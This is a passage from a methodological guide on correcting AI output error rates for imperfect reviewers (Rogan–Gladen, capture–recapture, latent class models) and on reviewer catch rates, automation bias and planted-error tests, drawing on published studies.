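With p, c and f again standing for the share of faulty outputs, the catch rate and the false alarm rate, reviewers will on average flag this share of outputs:

flagged share = p × c + (1 − p) × f

Missed faults lower the share of outputs that reviewers flag, and false alarms raise it. If reviewers catch 44% of faulty outputs and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones, the flagged share equals the true error rate only when about 15% of outputs are faulty. It overstates the error rate when fewer outputs are faulty and understates it when more are.

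Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, who wanted to know how common a disease was from the results of an imperfect test:

p = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose that in earlier tests with known errors, reviewers flagged 44% of faulty outputs and 10% of correct ones. If they now flag 12% of all outputs, the estimated error rate is (12 − 10)/(44 − 10), or 5.9%. In every 100 outputs, reviewers would then catch two or three of the roughly six faulty ones and wrongly flag about nine correct ones.

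If they flag only 8%, the estimate is (8 − 10)/(44 − 10), or −5.9%, which is impossible. Reviewers with these rates should flag about 10% of outputs even if every output is sound. In a batch of 200, they could flag 8% or less by chance about one time in five. In a batch of 2,000, the chance is about 0.1%, so the assumed rates are almost certainly wrong for these outputs, perhaps because the reviewers have become less strict since the test. A team that rounded the estimate up to zero would hide this problem and report that the system makes no errors. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator, also treats a negative result as inconsistent with the assumed rates.

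Wrong rates can also produce a believable estimate, and then nothing warns the team. The table shows how much the result depends on the two assumptions:

| Assumed catch rate | Assumed false alarm rate | Estimate if 12% flagged | Estimate if 8% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 10% | 5.9% | −5.9% |
| 60% | 10% | 4.0% | −4.0% |
| 44% | 5% | 17.9% | 7.7% |

Halving the false alarm rate triples the first estimate, while a much better catch rate changes it by only two percentage points. When most outputs are sound, even a small error in the false alarm rate has a large effect on the estimate, because that rate applies to every sound output.

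### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Chance affects the flagged share and also the two rates, since someone has to measure them on a limited number of known cases. If reviewers check n outputs, and the team measured f on m₀ sound outputs and c on m₁ faulty ones, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

√( s(1 − s)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² c(1 − c)/m₁ ) / (c − f)

where s is the flagged share. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For 1,000 outputs with 12% flagged, it depends on the known cases as follows (with negative lower ends set to zero):

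| Known sound outputs | Known faulty outputs | 95% interval around 5.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 to 23% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 to 23% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 to 14% |

Adding 900 sound cases here makes the interval much shorter, while adding 900 faulty ones barely shortens it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a procedure that accounts for this difference when choosing the mix of known cases.

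The formula divides by c − f, so the interval also widens when reviewers flag faulty outputs only slightly more often than sound ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative that avoids this division. Experts establish the right answers for a random sample, and the team then adjusts the fault rate that they find:

p = fault rate in sample + λ × (flagged share overall − flagged share in sample)

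If experts find that 6% of the sample is faulty, and reviewers flagged 14% of the sample but 12% of all outputs, the sample probably contains slightly more faults than usual. With λ at 0.3, the estimate falls to 5.4%. The team chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. This method needs a new expert sample for each AI system, whereas a team can reuse the Rogan–Gladen rates from an old system if its reviewers judge the new one equally well, which is risky to assume if the new system's faults are harder to see.

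Experts who check outputs that reviewers accepted may also check some kinds of output more often than others, and the team has to weight the results to correct for this. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts checked 100 claims that an AI verifier had accepted, including 11 that an AI judge had disputed, although disputed claims made up less than 4% of all accepted claims. Without weighting, the estimate of missed errors would have been about three times too high.

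No correction to an error rate helps much if the reviewers rarely notice faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automatic judge of AI agents that carry out transactions, and found that it recognised about a fifth of the failure patterns. A flag rate near zero from such a judge provides almost no information about the true failure rate. The paper suggests a true rate of three to six times the reported one, but as an illustration, not a measurement. Nobody had measured the judge's false alarm rate, and the share of failure patterns it recognised may differ from the share of individual failures it caught.

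### Capture–recapture with two reviewers

A team that doesn't know what share of faults each reviewer finds can estimate it from the overlap between two reviewers' findings. Ecologists use the same method, capture–recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose that two reviewers separately search the same set of outputs. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 are common to both. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40 errors, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, there must be 60:

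total errors = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the reviewers found 50 different errors (40 + 30 − 20), which leaves about 10 unfound. The usual approximate 95% interval for the total is 50 to 70, so 0 to 20 may remain unfound.

The method counts every finding as a real error. If each reviewer also reported 10 false alarms, all different, the estimate would be 50 × 40 / 20 = 100 errors instead of 60. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, describe an application to breast cancer screening that assumed there were no false alarms. A team reviewing AI outputs should have someone confirm each finding before making the estimate, which is feasible because the list is short.

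The calculation also assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find an error the first missed as one the first found. This assumption fails if some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose there are really 100 errors, 60 easy and 40 so hard that neither reviewer finds any of them. If the first reviewer finds two-thirds of the easy errors and the second finds half, they will on average find 40 and 30, with 20 in common. These counts are the same as before, so the estimate is still 60, but the reviewers have missed 50 errors instead of 10.

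The estimate can be too low even when the difference between easy and hard errors is less extreme. With 50 easy and 50 hard errors, two reviewers who each find 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones will find 50 each, with 34 in common. The estimate is then 74 errors, when there are 100.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on figures and the other on wording, they will find few of the same errors, and this small overlap will raise the formula's estimate of how many errors both missed.

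### Three or more reviewers

Verdicts from two reviewers are not enough to estimate both false alarms and missed faults. Two reviewers sort outputs into four groups: flagged by both, by only the first, by only the second, or by neither. The four counts must add up to the known total, so only three are free to vary. But there are five unknowns: the fault rate and each reviewer's false-alarm and missed-fault rates. Walter (1984), in *Measuring the reliability of clinical data*, therefore argued for three observers. Three reviewers sort outputs into eight groups, which gives seven free counts for seven unknowns.

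A latent class model treats the true state of each output as hidden, or latent. It looks for the fault rate and the reviewers' rates that make the observed counts most probable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to find them even when nobody knows the true answers. For outputs that are either faulty or sound, the procedure is:

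1. Guess which outputs are faulty, for example by taking the majority verdict.
2. Treat the guess as correct, and work out the fault rate and each reviewer's catch rate and false alarm rate.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each output is faulty, given who flagged it.
4. Work out the rates again, counting an output with a 90% probability as nine-tenths of a faulty one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

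Walter and Irwig fitted this kind of model to the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three readers each looked for thickening of the lung's lining. At least two readers saw it in 76 men, so the first guess is that these 76 had it. On that guess, reader 1 missed 11 of them, a catch rate of 85.5%, and flagged 23 of the other 1,616 men, a false alarm rate of 1.4%. The same calculation gives 75.0% and 3.7% for reader 2, and 84.2% and 1.3% for reader 3.

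Step 3 then compares two explanations for each pattern of verdicts. If readers 1 and 2 flagged a man and reader 3 did not, the probabilities are

thickening: 4.5% × 85.5% × 75.0% × 15.8% = 0.46%

no thickening: 95.5% × 1.4% × 3.7% × 98.7% = 0.05%

The first explanation is about nine times as likely as the second, so the man's probability of having thickening is about 90%.

Walter and Irwig's final estimates put the share of men with thickening at 5.4%, and the three readers' catch rates at 76%, 64% and 75%. Applying step 3 to these estimates gives:

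| Who saw thickening | Men | Probability that it was real |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,513 | 0.1% |
| Only reader 1 | 23 | 27% |
| Only reader 2 | 59 | 6% |
| Only reader 3 | 21 | 27% |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 12 | 95% |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 | 99% |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 11 | 95% |
| All three | 34 | nearly 100% |

By this calculation, about 92 men had thickening, 16 more than the count by majority verdict. The estimates are imprecise even with 1,692 X-rays, because so few of the X-rays showed thickening. The 95% interval for the share of men affected runs from about 1% to 10%, and reader 2's catch rate could be from about 31% to 98%.

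Dawid and Skene's method also works when there are more than two possible verdicts, but it then needs far more data. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. Each anaesthetist can mistake any of the four grades for any of the other three, so there are 12 error rates to estimate per anaesthetist and 60 in all. The share of patients in each grade is also unknown, which adds three more estimates because the four shares must sum to one. Walter and Irwig warn that such estimates are likely to be very unstable unless the sample is very large.

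### Two reviewers and two groups of outputs

Two reviewers can be enough if they judge two groups of outputs with different fault rates. Hui and Walter (1980) worked this out for medical tests in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. Each group provides three independent counts, and the six counts match the six unknowns: each test's catch rate and false alarm rate, and the share of ill people in each group.

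Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test:

| | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |
| Total | 555 | 1,322 |

A rough calculation shows why the two groups help. Hardly anyone in the school district had tuberculosis, so a positive Tine test with a negative Mantoux test was probably a false alarm. Of the 537 people there with a negative Mantoux test, 9 (1.7%) had a positive Tine test. Most people in the sanatorium had the disease, so a negative Tine test with a positive Mantoux test was probably a miss. Of the 918 people there with a positive Mantoux test, 31 (3.4%) had a negative Tine test. The full model, which also allows for errors in the Mantoux test, estimates that the Tine test has a false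 alarm rate of 1.6% and a miss rate of 3.1%. It also estimates that 2.7% of people in the school district and 72% in the sanatorium had tuberculosis.

Hui and Walter checked their estimated miss rates against 362 patients whose tuberculosis other researchers had confirmed by growing the bacteria. The Mantoux test had missed 3.0% of these patients and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the model's estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%. This comparison supports the estimated miss rates but does not test the false alarm rates.

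The counts alone don't determine which class is the faulty one, because the model would fit equally well if someone swapped the labels "ill" and "healthy" and changed the error rates to match. The team therefore has to assume that at least one reviewer does better than chance.

The method also requires each reviewer to have the same catch rate and false alarm rate in both groups. An organisation could use summaries of short documents as one group and summaries of long documents as the other, since their fault rates probably differ. But a reviewer may also catch a smaller share of the faults in summaries of long documents, which would make the estimates wrong.

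### The assumption that reviewers err independently

Both latent class models assume that when an output is faulty, one reviewer missing the fault doesn't make another reviewer more likely to miss it. They assume the same about false alarms on sound outputs. Hui and Walter thought this assumption reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. By that standard, the assumption was doubtful in their own example, where both tests looked for a skin reaction on the arm.

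Walter and Irwig expect people with similar training to make similar mistakes. When they do, their agreement counts as evidence of accuracy in the model, which usually underestimates their error rates. The model can also overestimate the error rate of a reviewer who disagrees with them. Reader 2 had the worst estimated rates in the X-ray study, but the researchers point out that readers 1 and 3 may have made the same errors as each other.

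Adding reviewers helps only if the new ones can notice faults that the others miss. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, that 40 of these have an omission nobody notices, and that each of three reviewers catches 75% of the other 60 and raises no false alarms. The model will estimate a fault rate of 6% and a catch rate of 75%, when the true figures are 10% and 45%. Four or more reviewers produce more counts than are needed to estimate the model, so the extra counts can be used to test its fit. Here, though, the model would fit perfectly, because reviewers would pass the outputs with unnoticed faults just as they pass sound ones.

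When all eight of Yorke's GPT-4o configurations gave the same label, that label differed from the human coders' label 21% of the time. A latent class model fitted to the eight configurations' labels would still give most of these unanimous labels a probability close to 1 of being correct.

### A test with 100 planted errors

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) provides data to test the independence assumption, because the total number of planted errors is known. Litvak put 10 errors into each of 10 psychology papers, some by altering text and some by deleting it. The reviewers were nine configurations of Claude, GPT and Gemini models and two commercial AI tools for reviewing papers. Individually they caught between 30 and 71 of the 100 errors. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. One was the deletion of a statement that the researchers had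 reported all their measures.

If the systems had missed errors independently, the share missed by all eleven would be the product of their individual miss rates, which comes to 0.02 errors out of 100. Several of the systems are close relatives, so a fairer test takes only the best one from each of the five makers:

0.29 × 0.40 × 0.58 × 0.43 × 0.70 = 0.02

That is two errors out of 100, but these five systems missed at least seven. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing seven or more would be less than 1%.

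Capture–recapture gives a similar result if the nine model configurations are treated as one reviewer and the two commercial tools as another. The configurations caught 91 errors. The tools caught 57 and 30, so together they caught between 57 and 87, only two of which the configurations had missed. The estimated total is therefore between 91 × 57 / 55 and 91 × 87 / 85, or 93 to 94 errors. A team relying on this estimate would have thought that at most about one error was left, when there were seven.

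Litvak also ran the general-purpose models on the papers three times, and the repeats found no additional errors.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, so these results can't support a Rogan–Gladen correction. The systems made between 125 and 704 comments on the ten papers, and the ones that caught more errors generally commented more, so some of their success may come from commenting on almost everything. Litvak used a language model to classify which comments matched a planted error, and checked only some of the classifications.

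Human reviewers may miss different things than AI systems do. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine selections of studies for a review, two made by people and the rest using language models. Of the 316 studies that proved relevant, seven appeared in only one selection, which was always one made by people. This suggests that a person and an AI system are closer to independent reviewers than two AI systems are. However, the researchers could confirm a study as relevant only if at least one of the original selections included it, so they can't tell how many relevant studies all of them missed.

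### What to report

A team should report the estimate, its interval and the assumption behind it. For the examples above, a report could include:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, 12% flagged, rates measured on 1,000 sound and 100 faulty outputs | 5.9% of outputs are faulty | 0 to 14% | Reviewers do as well on these outputs as on the test cases |
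| Capture–recapture | 60 errors, of which 10 are unfound | 50 to 70 errors | All findings are real errors, and the reviewers miss errors independently |
| Latent class model, three X-ray readers | 5.4% of men have thickening | 1% to 10% | The readers make mistakes independently |

The interval accounts only for chance. If the assumption is wrong, more data will narrow the interval without bringing the estimate closer to the truth.

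To test how much the estimate depends on the assumption, the team can repeat the calculation with some errors that no reviewer can find. If these make up a share h of all errors, the capture–recapture total rises from 60 to 60/(1 − h). With h at 7%, as in Litvak's benchmark, there would be about 65 errors, about 15 of them unfound. With h at 40%, there would be 100 errors, 50 of them unfound. The two reviewers' findings would be the same in either case, so the team needs other evidence to choose h, such as whether reviewers catch planted errors of the kinds it suspects everyone is missing.

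## How many errors reviewers catch, and why they miss the rest

The 44% catch rate and 10% false alarm rate in the Rogan–Gladen example come from an experiment with planted errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The participants then saw an AI system's score and reasons for each quality, and rated how much they agreed. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points.

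An error counted as caught if the expert rated their agreement at 2 or lower on a five-point scale. Experts caught 29% of the planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They caught undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

The researchers had excluded planted errors that nobody could verify from the video alone, so experts would probably catch fewer of the errors that require outside knowledge to spot. One video contained such an error by accident. Its narrator said that cells copy their DNA in the first phase of division, but they copy it before division starts. The AI system noticed the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct.

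### Checking an agent's answers

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied errors that an agent made by itself. Their agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and shows the user its steps, summaries and screenshots. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer.

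The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist showed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. The 12 participants caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked text and 15 of 23 with the checklist. But each display was used for different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

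For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to Magentic-UI's usual display and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Sound answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
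| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught the same number of errors with the new display as with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% only because nobody rejected a sound answer. Participants also became more confident when they were wrong, which could make them less likely to check again.

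The differences in speed and overall confidence could be due to chance, since the study was small and the 95% intervals for both are consistent with no effect. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. The checklist may explain some of the false confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand and marked a requirement as met whenever the agent claimed to have met it, so the checklist could show green ticks for a wrong answer.

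### Catch rates compared

Fox and colleagues collected other published figures for human reviewers. In a study by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. In another, by Shen and colleagues, 12 radiologists looked for missing words that a reader could notice from the rest of the report. A third study, *CARE* (2026), describes a tool that flags missing and invented content in medical summaries. In that study, clinicians looked for omissions with the source document beside them.

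| Reviewers and task | Errors caught | Sound outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 12 teaching experts, AI scores for videos | 44% | 10% |
| 12 technology workers, a web agent's answers | 54% | 8% with the usual display, 0% with the new one |
| Physicians, AI-drafted messages to patients | 25% to 33% | – |
| 12 radiologists, missing words in reports | 62% on average (42% to 92%) | – |
| Clinicians, omissions in medical summaries | 50% | – |

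Fox and colleagues give no false alarm rates for the last three rows, so those catch rates are hard to interpret, because a reviewer who flagged everything would catch 100% of errors. Fox and colleagues also cite results for two physicians, who correctly said whether a clinical text contained an error in 81% and 69% of cases. Those figures measure overall accuracy, so they don't belong in the table.

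Some reviewers raise very few false alarms. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists read reports containing zero to seven inserted errors. In 32 readings of reports without inserted errors, they noted only three errors, none clinically significant. They noted an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two inserted errors, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. These counts may include errors that nobody inserted, so they don't give an exact catch rate, but they suggest that the radiologists missed some errors in the reports with the most inserted errors.

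The figures come from small studies of different tasks, so an organisation can't assume any of them applies to its own reviewers. They do show that trained people deliberately checking for errors often miss around half of them.

### When advice makes a reviewer wrong

Automation bias is easiest to measure when people answer a question before they see the AI system's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each. After each answer, the physician saw what an AI system called CORA had answered, along with the sources it cited, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

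In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of them. (The other six harmful changes happened when CORA's answer was right.) Physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported CORA's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they didn't.

This result doesn't prove that the citations misled the physicians. They rated the sources themselves, and those who were sure of their own answers may have read the sources more critically. Still, a citation that looks relevant doesn't protect against a wrong answer.

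Rejecting good advice caused more errors in this study than accepting bad advice. In 171 cases, the physician was initially wrong and CORA was right, and in 61 of those the physician's final answer was still wrong. By the paper's counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer it gave. Training reviewers simply to distrust the system could therefore increase their errors.

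In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. The experts generally did better with the AI system, but the researchers report an automation bias rate of about 7%, counting cases in which an expert abandoned a previously correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI.

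A reviewer can also move part of the way towards a wrong number, which a count of overturned answers may miss. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI system estimates 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the weight on the AI's advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. A weight near 0.5 can be sensible if the advice is good and independent, so it is not by itself a sign of bias. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less.

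### Why published rates of automation bias differ

The same behaviour can give very different rates, depending on which cases the researchers count. The 17 dermatology cases in which a physician gave up a right answer for wrong advice illustrate this:

| Compared with | Number of cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the physician was right and CORA wrong | 48 | 35% |
| All cases where CORA was wrong | 92 | 18% |
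| All cases where the physician was right at first | 521 | 3% |
| All cases | 736 | 2% |

The first rate measures how often wrong advice misleads a reviewer who knows better. The last rate measures the share of all work that suffers, and it depends heavily on how often the AI system is wrong. If CORA had made half as many errors and the physicians had behaved the same way, the last rate would have been about 1%. A low value for that rate can therefore mean that the system is good, even if its reviewers are no more alert.

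Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier medical studies in which 6% to 11% of cases went from right to wrong after bad advice. They also cite a meta-analysis in which faulty decision support made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. Unlike the first range, this figure is a relative increase, so if doctors would otherwise be wrong in 20% of cases, they would be wrong in about 25% with faulty support.

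Researchers also differ in what they count as a response to an error. The teaching experts disagreed with 44% of planted scores but changed their own scores in only 21% of those cases, compared with 17% when the AI's score was sound. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. But the experts had already given their own scores, so those who disagreed with a planted score had no reason to change theirs, and counting changes would be a poor measure of their alertness. If their task had been to correct the AI's scores, leaving a wrong score in place would have been a failure.

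### Rare faults

Reviewers flag an output when it looks suspicious enough. When few outputs are faulty, most flags are false alarms, as the first example of 1,000 outputs showed, so reviewers may start to accept doubtful outputs.

Signal detection theory, a statistical model of such decisions, shows what this could cost. It measures how well reviewers can distinguish faulty outputs from sound ones by

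d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the teaching experts, d′ is −0.15 − (−1.28), or 1.13. If they distinguished faulty outputs from sound ones equally well but needed more or less suspicion before flagging one, their results would be:

| False alarm rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 61% |
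| 10% | 44% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 1% | 12% |

Reviewers who reduced their false alarms from 10% to 1% would miss most of the errors they used to catch, even if they were still as good at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. This estimate assumes that reviewers' suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of output. The assumption seems reasonable here because it predicts that a planted error would get a lower agreement rating than a sound score 79% of the time, close to the measured 77%.

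Laboratory experiments on visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The size of this effect for AI outputs is less certain. Errors made up about a quarter of the outputs in the *EduPanel* test and half of them in the last agent study. Faults are usually rarer in ordinary work, so reviewers there may catch a smaller share than these two studies suggest.

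### Volume and time pressure

An AI system can produce more text than anyone needs to review. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals who received AI-drafted replies to patients, using logs from a large health system in New York City. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of the messages never got one. Drafting replies only on request would have given the professionals much less to read.

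Physicians might spend more time editing AI-generated replies to patients than they would have spent writing their own, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). It describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, in which researchers compared AI-generated replies with real ones. A reviewer who is losing time this way has a strong reason to accept a draft that seems good enough.

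Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure by limiting the time for half of the images. Experts did not give up correct estimates more often under time pressure, but when they did, their errors were larger. They also relied more on the AI system when they had less time, and its help offset some of the harm that time pressure did to unaided estimates. An organisation that measured only the number of overturned answers would have missed the increase in the size of the errors.

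People may be doing something else while they supervise agents. Eight of the 12 participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the agent running while they worked on other tasks. But they found it hard to reconstruct what had happened when they came back, because the record was long and repetitive. Participants in the last study said they would check less carefully in daily life than in the experiment, especially when little was at stake.

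### Convincing explanations

Participants who accepted a wrong answer from the web agent often explained that its steps looked reasonable. In the second study, participants did worst with the flowchart, the display that focused most on those steps. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly. For example, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to an online order and believed it, although the order contained only two of them.

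People also tended to check whatever was easiest to verify. In the last study, they often repeated the arithmetic or compared a screenshot with the text beside it, but missed an error elsewhere in the run. Several of these checks would have passed even if the agent had used the wrong source. One participant in the first study noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

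None of these studies varied a text's fluency while keeping its content the same, so they don't show how much good writing alone makes reviewers less careful. There is better evidence that reviewers are less careful when explanations and sources make an answer look well supported, as CORA's citations did.

One remedy is to show reviewers what the agent left undone. Participants found the list of assumptions useful, and some used it to find errors. They also wanted to see what information the agent had looked for but failed to find. In the aquarium task, a line stating that the agent had found no price for a child would have pointed reviewers to the most common error.

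Software can also point reviewers to suspected faults in the output. In a small randomised test of *CARE*, three clinicians reviewed some summaries with the tool's flags and some without. All three noticed more real omissions themselves when they had the flags. The study also reports higher total coverage of omissions, but it counts an omission as covered whenever the tool flagged it, and the clinicians themselves highlighted only 52.2% of the flagged omissions. Nobody recorded whether the clinicians accepted or rejected each flag, or scored their final summaries, so the benefit to a patient's record is unknown.

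### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers are often advised to give their own answer before seeing the AI's to reduce automation bias, and the teaching experts, dermatologists and pathologists all did so. None of these studies had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show how much the order helps. Answering first doesn't eliminate the bias, though. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had already written down the right answer still gave it up in 17 of 48 cases.

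The teaching experts were much harder to mislead. According to the published rates, they moved their own score towards the planted one in only about 11 of 312 cases. Dong and colleagues had told them that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores instead of copying them. But the tasks differ too much to attribute the experts' resistance to either this warning or the order of judging.

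Seeing the AI's scores also helped the experts when those scores were sound. Their average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when the researchers based the reference scores on the experts' own first ratings, which the AI had not influenced. Nobody scored the videos a second time without the AI's help, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

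Judging first takes extra time, but it also records what reviewers thought before they saw the AI's advice. Without the dermatologists' first answers, nobody could have distinguished the 17 cases in which wrong advice changed a right answer from the 44 in which both the dermatologist and CORA were wrong from the start.

### Adding a second reviewer

Breast cancer screening programmes in several countries have two radiologists read each X-ray separately. If they disagree, a third reader or a joint discussion settles the case, a step called arbitration. An organisation could review AI outputs the same way.

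The benefit depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and that each reviewer independently catches 44% of faulty outputs and flags 10% of sound ones, like the teaching experts. The expected results are:

| Procedure | Errors caught | False alarms | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 22 | 95 | 1,000 |
| Two reviewers, flag if either does | 34 | 181 | 2,000 |
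| Two reviewers, equally good arbiter | 21 | 27 | 2,196 |
| Two reviewers, better arbiter | 29 | 27 | 2,196 |

Arbitration by an equally good third person catches slightly fewer errors than a single reviewer, because two people must notice each error and each person misses more than half. The main benefit is far fewer false alarms. If each reviewer caught 62% of errors, like the average radiologist in the earlier table, arbitration would raise the catch rate to 68%.

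The better arbiter in the last row catches 80% of the disputed faults and wrongly rejects 10% of the disputed sound outputs. These rates may be realistic for a specialist who has more time and can read both reviewers' reasons. At five minutes a check, this procedure takes about 183 hours, compared with 83 for one reviewer. With the extra 100 hours, reviewers catch seven more errors and avoid 68 false alarms, which may be worth the time for medical notes but hardly for internal memos.

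These calculated results depend on the same doubtful assumption as capture–recapture, that reviewers miss errors independently. A second teaching expert would not have caught the mistake about DNA, since all 12 accepted it. Choosing better reviewers can also help. The best radiologist in Shen's study caught 92% of the missing words and the worst caught 42%. Adding a second, independent reader to an average one would make a smaller difference, raising the share caught from 62% to 85%.

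### Planting errors in live work

Airport security software sometimes inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards whether they noticed it. This tests the screener during ordinary work and makes weapons seem less rare. An organisation can plant errors among AI outputs for the same reasons.

If 1% of 5,000 monthly outputs are faulty and the organisation adds 100 outputs with planted errors, reviewers would see 150 faulty outputs among 5,100, or 2.9%. The higher rate might keep them more alert, but none of the studies described above tested this for AI outputs. At five minutes each, checking the extra outputs would take a little over eight hours a month, and someone would also have to prepare them.

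The main danger is that planted errors reach users. At a catch rate of 44%, reviewers would accept 56 of the 100 planted errors. The software therefore has to hold back every planted output, whatever the reviewer decides, and keep it out of other records and systems. An agent's actions need more care. For example, approving a planted payment must not send any money. If the organisation can't guarantee this, it should plant errors only in a separate test.

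The catch rate measured in live work covers real and planted faults together. If the organisation stops planting errors, faults will become rarer again and reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

### Running a planted-error test

The housing association from the earlier example could test the people who check its AI-written rent letters. It would first need letters that someone has confirmed as sound against the tenants' files. It could then proceed as follows:

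1. List the faults that reviewers have found in real letters, such as a wrong date, a wrong rent or a missing notice of the right to appeal.
2. Plant one fault in each of 100 letters, including small faults as well as obvious ones.
3. Have an expert who doesn't know the plan confirm that each fault is real and grade its severity.
4. Mix these letters with 200 sound ones and divide them among ten reviewers, so that each gets 10 faulty and 20 sound letters.
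5. Have the reviewers work at their normal speed with their usual tools, without telling them which letters are part of the test or how many contain faults.
6. Count a fault as caught only if the reviewer identifies it, and count every flag on a sound letter as a false alarm.

The expert's grading matters because a planted error may be less serious than its designer intended, and a reviewer who ignores a harmless error is not necessarily careless. In *RadMatch*, the researchers meant every inserted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the invented findings as insignificant.

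Identifying the fault matters because a reviewer can flag a letter for the wrong reason. If a letter states the wrong rent but the reviewer objects only to the greeting, the flag isn't evidence that the reviewer checked carefully.

If the reviewers catch 44 of the 100 planted faults, the exact 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 34% to 54%. If they flag 20 of the 200 sound letters, the interval for the false alarm rate runs from 6% to 15%. At five minutes a letter, the test takes 25 hours of reviewing. To plan for a different margin, the association can use

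planted errors needed = 0.96 / margin²

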